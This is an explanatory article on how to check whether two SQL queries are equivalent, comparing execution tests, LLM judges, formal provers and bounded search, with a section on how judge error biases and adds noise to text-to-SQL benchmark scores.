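A test suite can still miss a difference. If two queries are identical except that one ends in `LIMIT 1000`, they match on every database where the query without the limit returns 1,000 rows or fewer. *Few Rows Tell Them Apart* mentions two query pairs, from the tests of a solver-based checker, whose smallest counterexamples have more than a thousand rows.

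The test databases must also satisfy their declared schemas. Ascoli and colleagues traced ETM's few remaining false acceptances to benchmark databases that did not. For example, if the schema requires names to be unique but the data contain a duplicate, adding DISTINCT changes the result. That mismatch is not a counterexample to equivalence, because the two queries would return the same result on any valid database.

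### When the same query returns different results

Running code is not always repeatable either. Suppose a query sorts students by score and keeps the first, and two students tie for the highest score. SQL doesn't specify which student the query should return. The database might return Emily today and Liam after somebody adds an index, so the query could fail an execution check against itself.

Removing ties from the test data would solve this, but it would also hide a real difference. A query for everyone whose score equals the maximum returns both tied students, so the tie distinguishes it from the query that keeps only one. It's better to leave the tie in and check whether the two queries have the same set of possible results.

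Without ORDER BY, a database may return rows in any order, so the grader should ignore row order when comparing results unless the query specifies one.

Queries that use the current date can return different results depending on when they run. If one query for "orders in the last seven days" runs just before midnight and an equivalent one runs just after, they can return different orders. On a benchmark whose data end in 2023, both return nothing, and so do many wrong versions. Running every query with the same fixed date, chosen from the period the data cover, solves both problems.

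Averages and sums can also differ in the last decimal place because of rounding. Graders usually allow a small tolerance, but a tolerance that is too large will hide real errors.

These causes are easier to deal with than a judge's instability because most of them are visible in the query. A tester can check for LIMIT, a missing ORDER BY or a call to the system clock, and fix the test before running it.

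### Showing the results to a model

In *FLEX*, Kim, Jeon and colleagues (2024) combined an execution check with a model judge. They first tested the execution check alone on 200 machine-written BIRD queries, half of which returned the same result as the reference. Three SQL experts judged whether each query correctly answered the user's question, and found that 21 of the 100 queries with matching results were wrong and 17 of the 100 with different results were right.

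FLEX runs both queries, then gives a model one of two prompts. If the results match, the model isn't shown them and looks for errors that the data may have hidden, such as a wrong filter, mishandled NULLs or an overlooked tie. If the results differ, the model sees them and decides whether the difference matters. It might accept columns in a different order or a percentage written as a decimal, or conclude that the reference is wrong.

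The table shows how many of the experts' decisions each method matched. All the judges in it used GPT-4o.

| Method | Matching results (of 100) | Different results (of 100) | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Execution check alone | 79 | 83 | 0.62 |
| Zhao and colleagues' judge | 70 | 83 | 0.52 |
| FLEX | 88 | 99 | 0.87 |
| FLEX, always showing the results | 82 | 99 | 0.81 |
| FLEX, never showing the results | 88 | 94 | 0.82 |
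| FLEX without the reference | 72 | 56 | 0.29 |

Most of the improvement over execution came from the pairs with different results, where errors fell from 17 to 1. On the pairs with matching results, errors fell only from 21 to 12. GPT-4o was very good at deciding whether a visible difference mattered, but less good at finding an error that did not change the results on that data. Seeing matching results made it worse at this, apparently because it treated the match as a sign that the query was correct.

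A current model would probably find more of the hidden errors than GPT-4o did. Even in 2024, FLEX graded 1,534 queries in under 20 minutes for about $6, while volunteers took an average of two hours to grade 200.

### Whom the experts agreed with

Zhao and colleagues compared execution and model judges with SQL experts' labels of practical equivalence for 70 query pairs. Their prompt, Explain and Compare, had the model explain both queries before deciding whether they differed significantly.

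| Method | Agreed with the experts |
|---|---|
| Execution check | 40.0% |
| GPT-3.5, no solved examples | 72.9% |
| GPT-3.5, five solved examples | 74.3% |
| GPT-4o, no solved examples | 68.6% |
| GPT-4o, five solved examples | 78.6% |

These figures make execution look much worse than it is, because Zhao and colleagues picked the 70 pairs from cases where a model and the execution check disagreed. Across all 1,034 Spider questions they used, GPT-4o and execution agreed on 83% to 90% of queries, depending on which text-to-SQL system wrote them.

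A rough calculation shows how much the selection matters. Suppose execution and GPT-4o agree on 89.5% of queries, as they did for the best of the three systems, and the experts accept all of those shared verdicts. If the experts side with execution on 40% of the remaining queries and with GPT-4o on 60%, execution matches the experts on 93.7% of all queries and GPT-4o on 95.8%. The real figures would be lower, since the experts would reject some shared verdicts, but the gap would still be about two points.

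FLEX's 200 queries allow a fairer comparison in this respect, because Kim and colleagues didn't select them for disagreement. On these queries, execution agreed with the experts more often than Zhao and colleagues' judge did.

The preference test also doesn't show which method is better at judging semantic equivalence. The experts could call two queries practically equivalent even when the execution check had produced a counterexample, and the check would still be right that the queries were not semantically equivalent.

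### When the reference is wrong

A machine-written query can also fail because the reference is wrong. Liu and colleagues used their four judges to look for errors in the expert-written references for 106 questions about BIRD's financial database. Two of the researchers reviewed the 65 references that at least one judge had flagged, and classified 27 as errors, 16 as answers to ambiguous questions and 22 as false alarms. An independent annotator confirmed 23 of the 27 errors.

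The 27 candidate errors make up 25.5% of the references. One question is about 2 September 1998, but the reference selects 20 August 1997. Another asks for the oldest person, but the reference returns the youngest. The number of errors could be higher, because the researchers reviewed only the references that a judge had flagged.

Yang, Wang and colleagues, in *Automated Validating and Fixing of Text-to-SQL Translation with Execution Consistency*, found even more errors, with 810 faulty references among the 2,147 in Spider's test set (37.7%) and 768 among the 1,534 in BIRD's development set (50.1%). A software tool proposed corrections, and four students then reviewed every reference. The students spent 80 hours on each set, or two to three minutes per question, so they may have made mistakes.

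One of their examples, from Spider's training data, resembles the COUNT bug. The question asks for the name of each aircraft and the number of flights it has completed. The reference uses an ordinary join, which drops any aircraft without flights. On a database with two aircraft, only one of which has flown, the results are:

| Aircraft | Correct query | Reference query |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing | 0 flights | omits it |
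| Airbus | 1 flight | 1 flight |

When the reference query is wrong, an equivalence check marks a text-to-SQL system's correct query as wrong. A better judge, a larger test suite or a formal proof wouldn't help, because the two queries aren't equivalent.

Faulty references can also make wrong queries look right. More than 150 references in Spider's training set contain this join error, and three leading text-to-SQL models repeated it on ten similar questions. The models wrote the right join after Yang and colleagues retrained them on corrected data. Correcting the test references lowered the scores of six systems by 5.6 to 23.9 percentage points, which suggests that many of their queries had matched a wrong reference.

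Finding such errors requires comparing the reference with the question, and a model can help. Qwen3.6-27B flagged 85% of the 27 errors that Liu and colleagues identified, with a false alarm rate of 7.5%. The 85% is probably too high, because Qwen was one of the judges that produced the list. A reference with a substantial chance of being wrong is still far better than none. When Kim and colleagues removed the reference from the FLEX prompt, kappa fell from 0.87 to 0.29.

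### Rewrites of real queries

A query rewritten to run faster must still return the right rows, on next month's data as well as today's. At Microsoft, Narasayya and Chaudhuri asked GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 to speed up queries from four customers' databases and three benchmarks (*Leveraging Query Optimizers to Verify the Soundness of LLM-based Query Rewrites*). They then ran each rewrite and its original on the same data, and about 32% of the rewrites returned different results.

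*Few Rows Tell Them Apart* cites this industrial study but misreports it as finding that about a third of more than 3,100 rewrites of production queries failed. The 3,100 are the rewrites that remained after Narasayya and Chaudhuri discarded the failures, which implies that they started with roughly 4,600. Only about a third of the 3,100 came from customers' databases, and the rest came from benchmarks.

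Running the queries was an easy way to reject about 1,500 bad rewrites, but it couldn't show that the others were correct. The COUNT bug rewrite would pass this test for a warehouse where every part has had a shipment, then fail when someone adds a new part with no stock. Narasayya and Chaudhuri could prove equivalence for only 37% of the rewrites, and the rest may be correct or incorrect.

Microsoft's later tool, described in *Verified LLM-Based Query Rewriting for Microsoft SQL Server* (Lee, Dutt and colleagues, 2026), discards every rewrite that it can't prove equivalent and runs the others only to measure their speed. The proof attempt typically takes about a second, so trying it first also avoids running slow queries that the tool could never recommend. In one example, the tool considered five rewrites of a 20-second query, ran two of them, and found one that cut the time by more than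 98%.

### Choosing a check

The best check depends on what the user needs to know:

| Question | Start with | If the results match | If the results differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it safe to replace one query with another? | A proof, or a run if no proof is available | Require a proof | Reject |
| Is a query semantically equivalent to a trusted reference? | A test suite that targets likely mistakes | Have a model look for a counterexample, then run it | Reject, after ruling out ties and other unstable results |
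| Does a query give the user what they asked for? | A run on realistic data | Have a model look for hidden errors | Have a model decide whether the difference matters |
| Is the reference itself right? | A comparison with the question | – | – |

IBM's software follows a similar order for the third question but uses the model less. It accepts a query if the results match apart from missing or extra columns, and calls a model judge only when execution is inconclusive. This saves money, but the model doesn't check queries whose results matched by luck, which made up 21 of the 100 matches in Kim and colleagues' sample.

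Sometimes the person checking the queries can't access the database. Zhao and colleagues note that a company selling a text-to-SQL service usually doesn't own its customers' databases, which may contain sensitive information. They see this as a reason to use a model judge, which needs only the queries and the schema.

The schema is also enough to create a test database with invented rows, so the queries can still be run without access to the real data. Invented rows may lack the oddities of real ones, though. In the telecom table that Liu and colleagues studied, for instance, true and false are stored as text, and a query that treats them as numbers could fail there but pass on tidier data. The customer can cover such cases by running both queries on the real database and reporting only whether the results matched.

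A model judge is the best remaining option when nobody can run the queries, perhaps because they use functions specific to a system that is no longer available. It can also provide a quick first check while a developer is still writing a query. If a test database is available, though, running both queries first takes very little time, and a difference in their results may make the model's judgment unnecessary.

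## Can a verdict be checked instead of trusted?

If two queries return the same results on every test database, a developer may still ask a model whether they are equivalent. The model can support its verdict with evidence that the developer can check. For "not equivalent", it can supply a counterexample database, and the developer can run both queries on it. For "equivalent", it can write a formal proof for a proof checker to verify. If the evidence fails the check, the developer discards the verdict and tries again.

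If a verdict is accepted only when its evidence passes a check, a bad run leaves the question unanswered instead of producing a wrong answer. Evidence also makes verdicts repeatable, because a saved counterexample or proof will pass the same check later without another call to the model.

### One success is enough

Let q be the chance that one run produces valid evidence about a pair. If runs are independent, the chance that at least one of k runs does so is

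1 − (1 − q)^k

With q = 0.3, at least one of five runs succeeds 83% of the time (1 − 0.7⁵). One success is enough, even if the other four runs fail. The table compares this with a majority vote by a judge whose verdicts are right equally often.

| Chance that one run succeeds | Majority of 5 right | At least 1 of 5 finds evidence | At least 1 of 20 finds evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 68.3% | 99.0% | over 99.9% |
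| 30% | 16.3% | 83.2% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 0.9% | 41.0% | 87.8% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The hypothetical judge that gets the COUNT bug right on 60% of runs would need a majority vote over about 65 runs to be right 95% of the time. If each correct verdict comes with a database on which the two queries return different results, four runs are enough.

In practice q is lower than the chance of a right verdict, because a model can be right without valid evidence. For example, some models in the CETBench study correctly rejected broken programs but blamed a harmless difference.

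The average q also overstates how much repeated runs help. Suppose a model finds a counterexample on 60% of runs for half of the non-equivalent pairs and never finds one for the rest. Its average q is 30%, but five runs would find counterexamples for only 49.5% of the pairs, and more runs could not raise that above 50%. The remaining pairs would get no verdict, whereas a majority vote might give a wrong verdict on all of them.

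Failing to find a counterexample is only weak evidence of equivalence. If half of all pairs are equivalent and each run has a 30% chance of finding a counterexample for a non-equivalent pair, a pair with no counterexample after five runs still has a 14% chance of being non-equivalent.

The same approach works for programs. Running both programs would confirm each of the four real counterexamples that o4-mini found on PolyHuman.

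### How SeQLean uses a model

Gadgil, Gupta and Nair (2026), in *SeQLean*, combine automatic tools with a language model and accept nothing that fails a machine check. Their system uses Lean, a programming language that can also express and check mathematical proofs. It works roughly like this:

1. The system translates the schema and both queries into Lean, where each query becomes a function that takes tables and returns a set of rows.
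2. It generates many small databases and compares the two results on each. It takes some values from the queries themselves, because random text would almost never satisfy a condition such as `pass = 'pw123'`.
3. If it finds no difference, a conventional program tries to prove the queries equivalent, starting with quick methods such as rewriting both in a standard form.
4. If that also fails, the system sends the problem to a language model, along with up to 200 relevant theorems and definitions. The model replies with a proof or a counterexample.
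5. Lean checks the reply. If the check fails, the model sees the error messages and tries again, for up to five rounds.

The system ends with a proof, a counterexample or no verdict. Gadgil and colleagues tested it on rewrites from the Calcite optimizer and on Literature, a set of pairs from published research on query equivalence.

| | Calcite | Literature |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalent pairs | 393 | 35 |
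| Non-equivalent pairs | 4 | 29 |
| Proved without a model | 110 | 26 |
| Also proved by the model | 2 | 1 |
| Disproved without a model | 0 | 8 |
| Also disproved by the model | 0 | 7 |
| Settled | 112 of 397 (28%) | 42 of 64 (66%) |

The model was more useful for counterexamples than for proofs. It disproved seven of the 21 non-equivalent Literature pairs that the automatic search had missed, but proved only three of the 292 equivalent pairs left over from the two sets.

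That number is low partly because the automatic prover was already good. In a separate run with a weaker prover, the model raised the number of proofs from 68 to 91 on Calcite and from 9 to 27 on Literature. The full prover can find nearly all of those extra proofs by itself, so a model may be more useful to a team that hasn't spent months building a prover.

Of the 285 Calcite pairs that remained unsettled, 136 used SQL that the system couldn't translate. On another 128, the prover ran out of time, so a longer limit might settle some of them. On the last 21, the prover finished its search without a result.

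Gadgil and colleagues designed SeQLean for text-to-SQL systems that have no reference query. A model writes two queries for the same question, one meant to run fast and the other to be easy to read. If SeQLean proves them equivalent, the researchers take this as strong evidence that both are correct, because two incorrect queries would have to be wrong in exactly the same way. They consider that unlikely, but Yang and colleagues found that even different models can make the same join error. Two queries from one model could easily share a misreading of the question, and a proof that they are equivalent would not reveal it.

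### How provers work and how much they cover

Many tools for checking SQL turn each query into a formula that counts how often each row appears in the result. Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bound to be Complete*, give an example about hotels. One query uses `UNION ALL` to list the hotels with fewer than four stars followed by those that cost less than 500. The other lists only the hotels with fewer than four stars. If hotel(t) is the number of copies of row t in the table, and a condition in square brackets counts as 1 when true and 0 when false, the formulas are:

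- first query: hotel(t) × [star < 4] + hotel(t) × [price < 500]
- second query: hotel(t) × [star < 4]

The difference is hotel(t) × [price < 500], so any hotel that costs less than 500 is a counterexample. For less obvious pairs, the tools pass the formulas to a solver, a program that looks for values that make the formulas differ or shows that there are none.

SQLSolver, one of the strongest provers, tries to show that two such formulas are equal for databases of every size. It can't produce a counterexample when it fails. VeriEQL does the opposite kind of work, searching for a counterexample among all databases up to a chosen size. Singh and Bedathur counted how many pairs each tool could handle in 2024:

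| Test set | Pairs | SQLSolver | VeriEQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calcite | 232 | 232 (100%) | 119 (51%) |
| Spider pairs | 574 | 412 (72%) | 206 (36%) |
| Student queries | 499 | 151 (30%) | 14 (3%) |

Researchers often use Calcite to test provers, so full coverage there is weak evidence of how well a prover will do on other queries. SQLSolver could handle fewer than a third of the student queries, which are longer and use more features.

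GPT-4 gave a verdict on every pair, but it did badly on the ones that SQLSolver couldn't handle. It was right on 82% of the student queries within SQLSolver's range and 52% of the others. On the Spider pairs, the figures were 91% and 53%. Random guessing would score 50%, though Singh and Bedathur present the 52% as an advantage of using a model. A current model would probably do better, but a team that calls a model only when the prover fails will still be giving it the harder pairs.

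Tools that look for counterexamples have improved a lot. Ding and colleagues tested SQLution on 271 non-equivalent pairs, each consisting of a machine-written Spider query and its reference. SQLution found counterexamples for 269 of them, using tables with at most four distinct rows each, while VeriEQL found counterexamples for 81. SQLution took a median of 8 milliseconds on the pairs that both it and an earlier tool, Polygon, could disprove. A team can therefore run this kind of search on every pair before paying for any model calls.

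The 99% success rate may be slightly too high. The researchers labelled the pairs using SQLution's competitors and existing provers and checked the rest by hand, so they would have labelled a pair equivalent if both the tools and the people missed a subtle difference.

### When an empty search proves equivalence

A bounded search covers every database up to a certain size, called the bound. If it finds no counterexample, the queries agree on all of those databases but may differ on a larger one. Some differences need many rows before they appear:

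| Difference between the queries | Smallest table that reveals it |
|---|---|
| The COUNT bug | 1 row |
| Each VIP name once, or once per customer | 2 rows |
| Groups with `COUNT(*) >= 3`, or no groups at all | 3 rows |
| With or without `LIMIT 1000` | 1,001 rows |

Gadgil and colleagues ran a bounded checker on the pair of queries with `COUNT(*) >= 3`. It reported them equivalent with a bound of two rows per table and non-equivalent with a bound of three.

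They also describe a real pair of queries about weather stations with more than 150 rainy days in a year. Within seconds, a bounded checker reported that the two were equivalent. The verdict was right, but every database the checker tried was far too small for any station to qualify, so both queries always returned nothing. The checker would presumably also have accepted a query with the wrong threshold, such as 140 days.

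SQLution's results on Spider show the risk of stopping when a larger bound exposes no new differences. Ding and colleagues reported results only up to a bound of four because higher bounds had stopped exposing differences, but SQLution needed a bound of ten to show that the last two of the 271 pairs were not equivalent. *Bound to be Complete* also proves that no fixed bound catches every non-equivalent pair. The "complete" in its title means that the tool's counterexamples are always genuine, while its verdict of "equivalent" holds only up to the bound.

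SpotIt, a tool for checking text-to-SQL benchmarks, looks for a database with at most five rows per table on which a query and its reference give different results, and counts the query as correct if it finds none. *Few Rows Tell Them Apart* criticizes such uses of bounded search and notes that in one of VeriEQL's test sets, a fifth of the pairs for which the search found no difference were not equivalent. SpotIt's accuracy figures are therefore best read as upper limits on the share of queries that match the reference. Its check is still stricter than comparing results on a single test database.

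A search that finds no difference proves two queries equivalent if a theorem guarantees that any difference would appear within the search's bound. *Few Rows Tell Them Apart* provides such a theorem for queries that join tables and keep or remove duplicates, with the limit of 2^w × |Q| rows given earlier. Each VIP query refers to one table, and only the customer number affects how often a name repeats, so the limit is 2¹ × 1 = 2 rows. If a search of every database with up to two rows had found no difference, it would have proved the queries equivalent.

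The limit can grow quickly for wide tables. For a query that joins orders, items and products, it starts at 2⁶ × 3 = 192 rows. Under the theorem, a checker can merge the columns that neither query uses, which reduces the limit to 2³ × 3 = 24. Declaring keys can lower it further, because only columns in the key then count towards w. A checker may need far fewer rows than the limit. For one pair in the paper, the limit is 16 rows, but three are enough to show the difference.

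For many queries of this kind, a checker can decide whether two are equivalent by looking for a suitable way to match the variables of each query to those of the other. It needs to build a database only if someone wants to see a counterexample.

The theorem covers many comparisons with a fixed value, such as `price < 500`, but not all ranges on columns that the query doesn't return. It also doesn't cover conditions on aggregates, for which any limit on table size would have to depend on the numbers in the query. For example, a query that keeps only groups with `COUNT(*) >= 1000000` returns nothing on a table with fewer than a million rows, so no such table could distinguish it from a query that never returns anything.

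### When the prover has no answer

A system that rewrites queries has to decide what to do with a rewrite whose equivalence to the original it can neither prove nor disprove. *QUITE* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives such pairs to a language model. It first runs the prover SQLSolver. If SQLSolver returns "unknown", the model compares the rewrite with the original and corrects any differences it finds, repeating both steps until it is confident that the two are equivalent. If time runs out first, QUITE keeps the original query.

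Stopping at the time limit is safe because the user gets the original query, but nothing checks the model's confidence. Suppose a model wrongly approves a bad rewrite 20% of the time. If it judges the same rewrite five times and one approval is enough, the rewrite has a 67% chance of getting through (1 − 0.8⁵). Extra attempts can only help when the evidence is checked, but without a check they also give the model more chances to make a mistake. QUITE's model revises the rewrite between rounds, so the actual risk may be lower, but a loop like this still needs an independent check at the end.

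Microsoft's rewriting tool discards every rewrite that it can't prove equivalent. That can lose many good rewrites, since Narasayya and Chaudhuri could prove equivalence for only 37% of the rewrites that passed their tests.

An invented example shows what is at stake. Out of 1,000 rewrites, a prover confirms 400. Of the other 600, 570 are right and 30 are wrong. A model accepts 90% of the right ones and 20% of the wrong ones:

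| Policy | Good rewrites used | Bad rewrites used |
|---|---|---|
| Keep only proved rewrites | 400 | 0 |
| Ask a model about the rest | 913 | 6 |

The looser policy yields 513 faster queries but also lets through six bad rewrites. Each bad rewrite can give wrong answers every time it runs, and nobody knows which six they are. The strict policy is clearly better for a payroll or hospital database. An analyst exploring data might reasonably choose the looser one, especially if the system occasionally runs both versions of a query and compares the results.

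A team could also ask the model for a counterexample to each unproved rewrite. This would remove some incorrect rewrites without rejecting any correct ones, but those that remain could still be wrong.

### What a checked proof can still get wrong

A proof checker verifies a statement about a mathematical model of SQL. If that model behaves differently from the database that will run the queries, the verdict can be wrong even when the proof is valid.

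SeQLean treats every result as a set of rows. Like BIRD's rules, it therefore ignores duplicates, and it would count the two VIP queries as equivalent. A query can return duplicates even from a table that has none, as in the VIP example, so Gadgil and colleagues' argument that real tables rarely contain duplicate rows does not fully justify this choice. SeQLean also ignores `ORDER BY`, so two queries that sort the same rows in opposite directions count as equivalent.

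Arithmetic causes subtler problems. One of the proofs that Gadgil and colleagues highlight concerns a filter like this one, shown with different names:

```sql
SELECT sensor FROM readings GROUP BY sensor
HAVING AVG(level * level) >= AVG(level) * AVG(level);
```

SeQLean proves that the filter never removes a group, because variance can't be negative. The proof treats `level` as an exact fraction, but databases usually store such columns in floating point and round as they calculate. If a group contains 0.1 three times, adding the values in double precision gives 0.010000000000000002 on the left of the comparison and 0.010000000000000004 on the right, so the filter removes the group.

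Another of their proofs shows that a regression line always passes through the average point, which in SQL means that the intercept plus the slope times `AVG(x)` equals `AVG(y)`. If all the x values in a group are the same, calculating the slope means dividing by zero. Lean defines that division as 0, and the equation still holds. PostgreSQL returns NULL for both the slope and the intercept, so a group with a single row is a counterexample to the equation.

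Counterexamples can be wrong for similar reasons. SeQLean's search produced 15 for Calcite pairs, but none was for the four pairs that are actually non-equivalent, and the researchers withdrew all 15. They attribute the errors to flaws in their translation of SQL and to the search ignoring declared keys, which lets it generate databases that the schema forbids. When VeriEQL ran without such constraints, only one of its 23 counterexamples was genuine, compared with four out of four when it ran with them.

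False counterexamples are easy to catch outside the prover. A real database with the keys declared will reject rows that violate them, and running both queries on the remaining data shows whether the results differ. A false proof of equivalence is harder to catch, but running a test suite on the real system might expose it, so testing is still worthwhile after a proof.

A proof of equivalence can depend on an unstated assumption. SeQLean can take a list of possible assumptions and report which ones an equivalence needs. In one example, a query that adds up a stored `total` column is equivalent to one that adds up `qty * price` only if the stored totals are correct. SeQLean reports that this assumption is necessary and gives a counterexample, a row with a total of 1 and a product of 0. It also reports that two other candidates, a positive quantity and unique order numbers, are unnecessary.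 Someone who knows the data can then check whether the stored totals are correct instead of judging the whole pair of queries.

Many SQL features are still unsupported. SeQLean can't translate `LIMIT`. SQLution can, but it doesn't support window functions (used for running totals, for example) or recursive queries (which can follow a chain of managers up to the head of a company). It also excludes queries whose result depends on how the database breaks ties, so Ding and colleagues dropped 37 of their 1,034 original Spider pairs.

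Practical equivalence can't be proved, because it depends on what a person wants, but a prover can sometimes establish some of what the person needs. For instance, SeQLean can show that every row returned by a query for eligible voters in a constituency also appears in a list of everyone aged 18 or over. A counterexample can also help. If it shows that one query leaves out parts with no stock and no shipments, the person can decide whether those parts matter.

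## What does judge error do to a benchmark score, and what should be reported?

When a judge grades a text-to-SQL system, the system's score is usually the share of its queries that the judge calls equivalent to the reference. That score can differ from the true share for three reasons:

- The benchmark contains only some of the questions people might ask, and another set might have been easier or harder.
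- The judge might have given different verdicts on another run.
- The judge's false acceptances and false rejections rarely cancel out, which biases the score.

Extra questions and extra runs reduce chance error, but they leave the bias as it was.

### More runs or more questions

Suppose a judge accepts 80% of 500 pairs. A single yes-or-no verdict then has a variance of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, split this kind of variance into two parts. One part, b, measures how much the chance of acceptance differs from pair to pair. The other, w, is the average of p(1 − p), which measures the scatter between runs on the same pair. For N pairs with R runs each, the standard error of the average score is

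√((b + w/R) / N)

Because w is half the chance that two runs disagree, it is 0.06 for a judge like o4-mini, whose runs disagreed on 12% of pairs. That leaves 0.10 for b.

| Pairs | Runs per pair | Judge calls | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 500 | 1.8 points |
| 500 | 5 | 2,500 | 1.5 points |
| 500 | Unlimited | – | 1.4 points |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1.3 points |

Doubling the number of pairs helps more than any number of extra runs. But each new question needs a reference query, which may take an expert several minutes to write. Five runs per pair would be the best choice here under Zhou and colleagues' cost formula if a new pair cost about 42 times as much as one judge call.

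Their own data show a similar limit on what repetition can do. They had 16 models solve 99 programming problems five times with each of two prompts, and LeetCode's test suites graded the programs. Unlimited runs would have narrowed the confidence interval by 14% for the median model and by 23% at most. Results varied between runs because the models wrote different programs, since the grading was almost deterministic. On average, a model got the same result on all five runs for about 80% of the problems, so there was little variation for repetition to average out.

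Repeated verdicts on the same pair are often mistakenly treated as verdicts on new pairs. Five runs on 500 pairs give 2,500 verdicts, and treating these as independent gives a standard error of 0.8 points instead of 1.5. In Zhou and colleagues' data, intervals calculated this way were about half as wide as they should have been for predicting performance on new problems. With the correct intervals, 12 of the 15 comparisons between neighbours in their ranking were too close to call.

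Sometimes only the existing 500 pairs matter, for example when a team reruns a fixed test after every software update. The choice of questions then adds no error, and five runs cut the standard error from 1.1 points to 0.5. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) notes that NIST, the US standards agency, treats accuracy on a benchmark and accuracy on questions in general as separate quantities in its guidance.

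### Comparing two systems

Repetition is more useful when two systems answer the same questions, because hard questions tend to lower both scores and much of that effect cancels in the difference. Suppose each system has the variances above, and the two systems' chances of acceptance on each question have a correlation of 0.75. The standard error of the difference is then 1.8 points with one run and 1.2 with five. Ignoring the pairing would give 2.5 points for one run.

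*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found that in paired comparisons of models, scores typically varied more between runs than they did from the sampling of questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, pairing and averaging over runs reduced the smallest detectable difference between two typical models from 11 points to between 2 and 4.

Most of this scatter may come from the system being tested. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), which used a panel of three judges, found that variation in the tested systems' answers contributed 1.6 to 3.1 times as much variance as the judging did. A team that can make five judge calls per question should usually have the system write five queries and judge each once, because judging one query five times averages out only the judge's scatter.

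### How bias changes a score

The revised Microsoft judge accepted 95% of equivalent pairs and 16.25% of the others in its synthetic test. If a system's queries are truly equivalent to the reference a share t of the time, this judge gives it an expected score of

0.95t + 0.1625(1 − t)

| True share | Expected score | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.3% | +16.3 points |
| 50% | 55.6% | +5.6 points |
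| 76.5% | 76.5% | 0 |
| 95% | 91.1% | −3.9 points |

The judge makes weak systems look better than they are and strong ones look worse, so the differences between them shrink. The systems in the second and last rows truly differ by 45 points, but their scores differ by about 35. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that every imperfect judge produces this pattern as long as it accepts right answers more often than wrong ones.

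Averaging more runs brings the weaker system's score closer to 55.6%, not to its true score of 50%. Majority voting can change the judge's error rates, but persistent errors still bias the score. Adding questions can make the result more misleading, because the confidence interval narrows around the wrong score. With 500 pairs, the 95% interval runs from about 51% to 60%, which already excludes the true score, and with 10,000 pairs it runs from 54.7% to 56.6%.

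### Correcting the score

If the judge's two error rates are known, the formula can be turned around:

true share = (score − false acceptance rate) / (1 − false rejection rate − false acceptance rate)

For the weaker system, this is (0.556 − 0.1625) / 0.7875, or 50%. Rogan and Gladen published the method in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test, and Lee and colleagues recommend it for LLM judges.

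The judge's error rates have to be estimated from labelled pairs, and any uncertainty in those rates carries over to the corrected score. Zeng and colleagues used 80 equivalent and 80 non-equivalent pairs. The table applies Lee and colleagues' standard error formula to the system that is right half the time, assuming half the labelled pairs are equivalent.

| Pairs the judge grades | Labelled pairs | Standard error of corrected score |
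|---|---|---|
| 500 | 160 | 4.1 points |
| 500 | 800 | 3.1 points |
| Unlimited | 160 | 3.0 points |
| 500 | Error rates known exactly | 2.8 points |

Without the correction, the standard error is 2.2 points, but around the wrong number.

Labelling 160 of the system's own queries by hand, without the judge, would give a standard error of 4.0 points, slightly better than the first row. The judge may therefore not be worth using for a single system. It becomes useful when a team can apply the same error rates to many systems or versions. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers, and none gave a more precise estimate than the same number of human labels used directly. GPT-4.1 mini did on an easier benchmark.

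The correction still works if the labelled sample and the benchmark have different shares of equivalent pairs, so a team can use a balanced sample to correct the score of a system that is right 90% of the time. But the judge must accept equivalent pairs at the same rate in the sample as in the benchmark, and the same must hold for non-equivalent pairs.

The corrected score still estimates only how often the system matches the references, including the faulty ones.

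### When correction makes things worse

A judge's error rates often depend on which system wrote the queries. Suppose two text-to-SQL systems are each right 80% of the time, and the judge accepts 95% of the correct queries from both. It also accepts 16.25% of system A's wrong queries and 30% of system B's, perhaps because B's mistakes look more like the reference queries. The raw scores are then 79.25% for A and 82% for B. Correcting both scores with A's error rates gives 80% for A and 83.5% for B, which increases B's false lead from 2.75 points to 3.5.

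*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a much worse case, in which two models answered biology exam questions. Gemma 3 12B's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5 7B's. The table shows the difference each method estimated with two judges.

| Method | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | +4.8 |
| Raw scores | −12.7 | −11.5 |
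| Correction with shared error rates | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Correction with separate error rates | −0.2 | −6.6 |
| PPI++ | +14.9 | +13.7 |

The shared correction ranked the better model far below the other, with confidence intervals that excluded zero. Mistral Large accepted Gemma's right answers only about 9 percentage points more often than its wrong ones, compared with 38 points for Qwen's. The correction divides by this gap, so a small gap magnifies any mistake in the error rates. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false confidence, but one interval then ran from −63.5 to +52.8 points.

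PPI++ instead starts with human labels on a sample of each system's own answers and uses the judge to adjust for how that sample differs from the rest. If people accept 50% of the sample, and the judge accepts 56% of the sample but 54% of the whole benchmark, the estimate can fall by up to two points. The method gives this adjustment less weight when the judge is poor. In biology, it got the direction of the difference right but overstated its size.

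Fiedler recommends measuring the judge's error rates separately for each system before using shared rates. This means the judge saves less human labeling, but a team could do it once for a few representative systems. If the judge can barely distinguish right from wrong answers for one of these systems, the team should replace the judge or rely on human labels.

### Effects on rankings

A judge can produce a stable ranking even when many of its verdicts change between runs. In Ayyagari's study of judges that choose the better chatbot answer, the main judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, changed about 5% of its verdicts between runs. On both benchmarks, the same models made up its top one, top three and top five in all ten runs. But two Llama models in the middle of one ranking, with win rates of 39.6% and 39.3%, swapped places in four of the ten runs.

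Rankings from noisier judges changed more between runs. On Arena-Hard, the top three models differed in at least 51% of comparisons between two runs when Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the judge, and the top five differed in 53% when Sonnet 4.6 was. Claude Haiku 4.5 almost never changed a verdict, but its top five still differed at least 36% of the time because two models were almost tied for fifth place. A ranking's stability therefore depends on both the judge and how close the models are.

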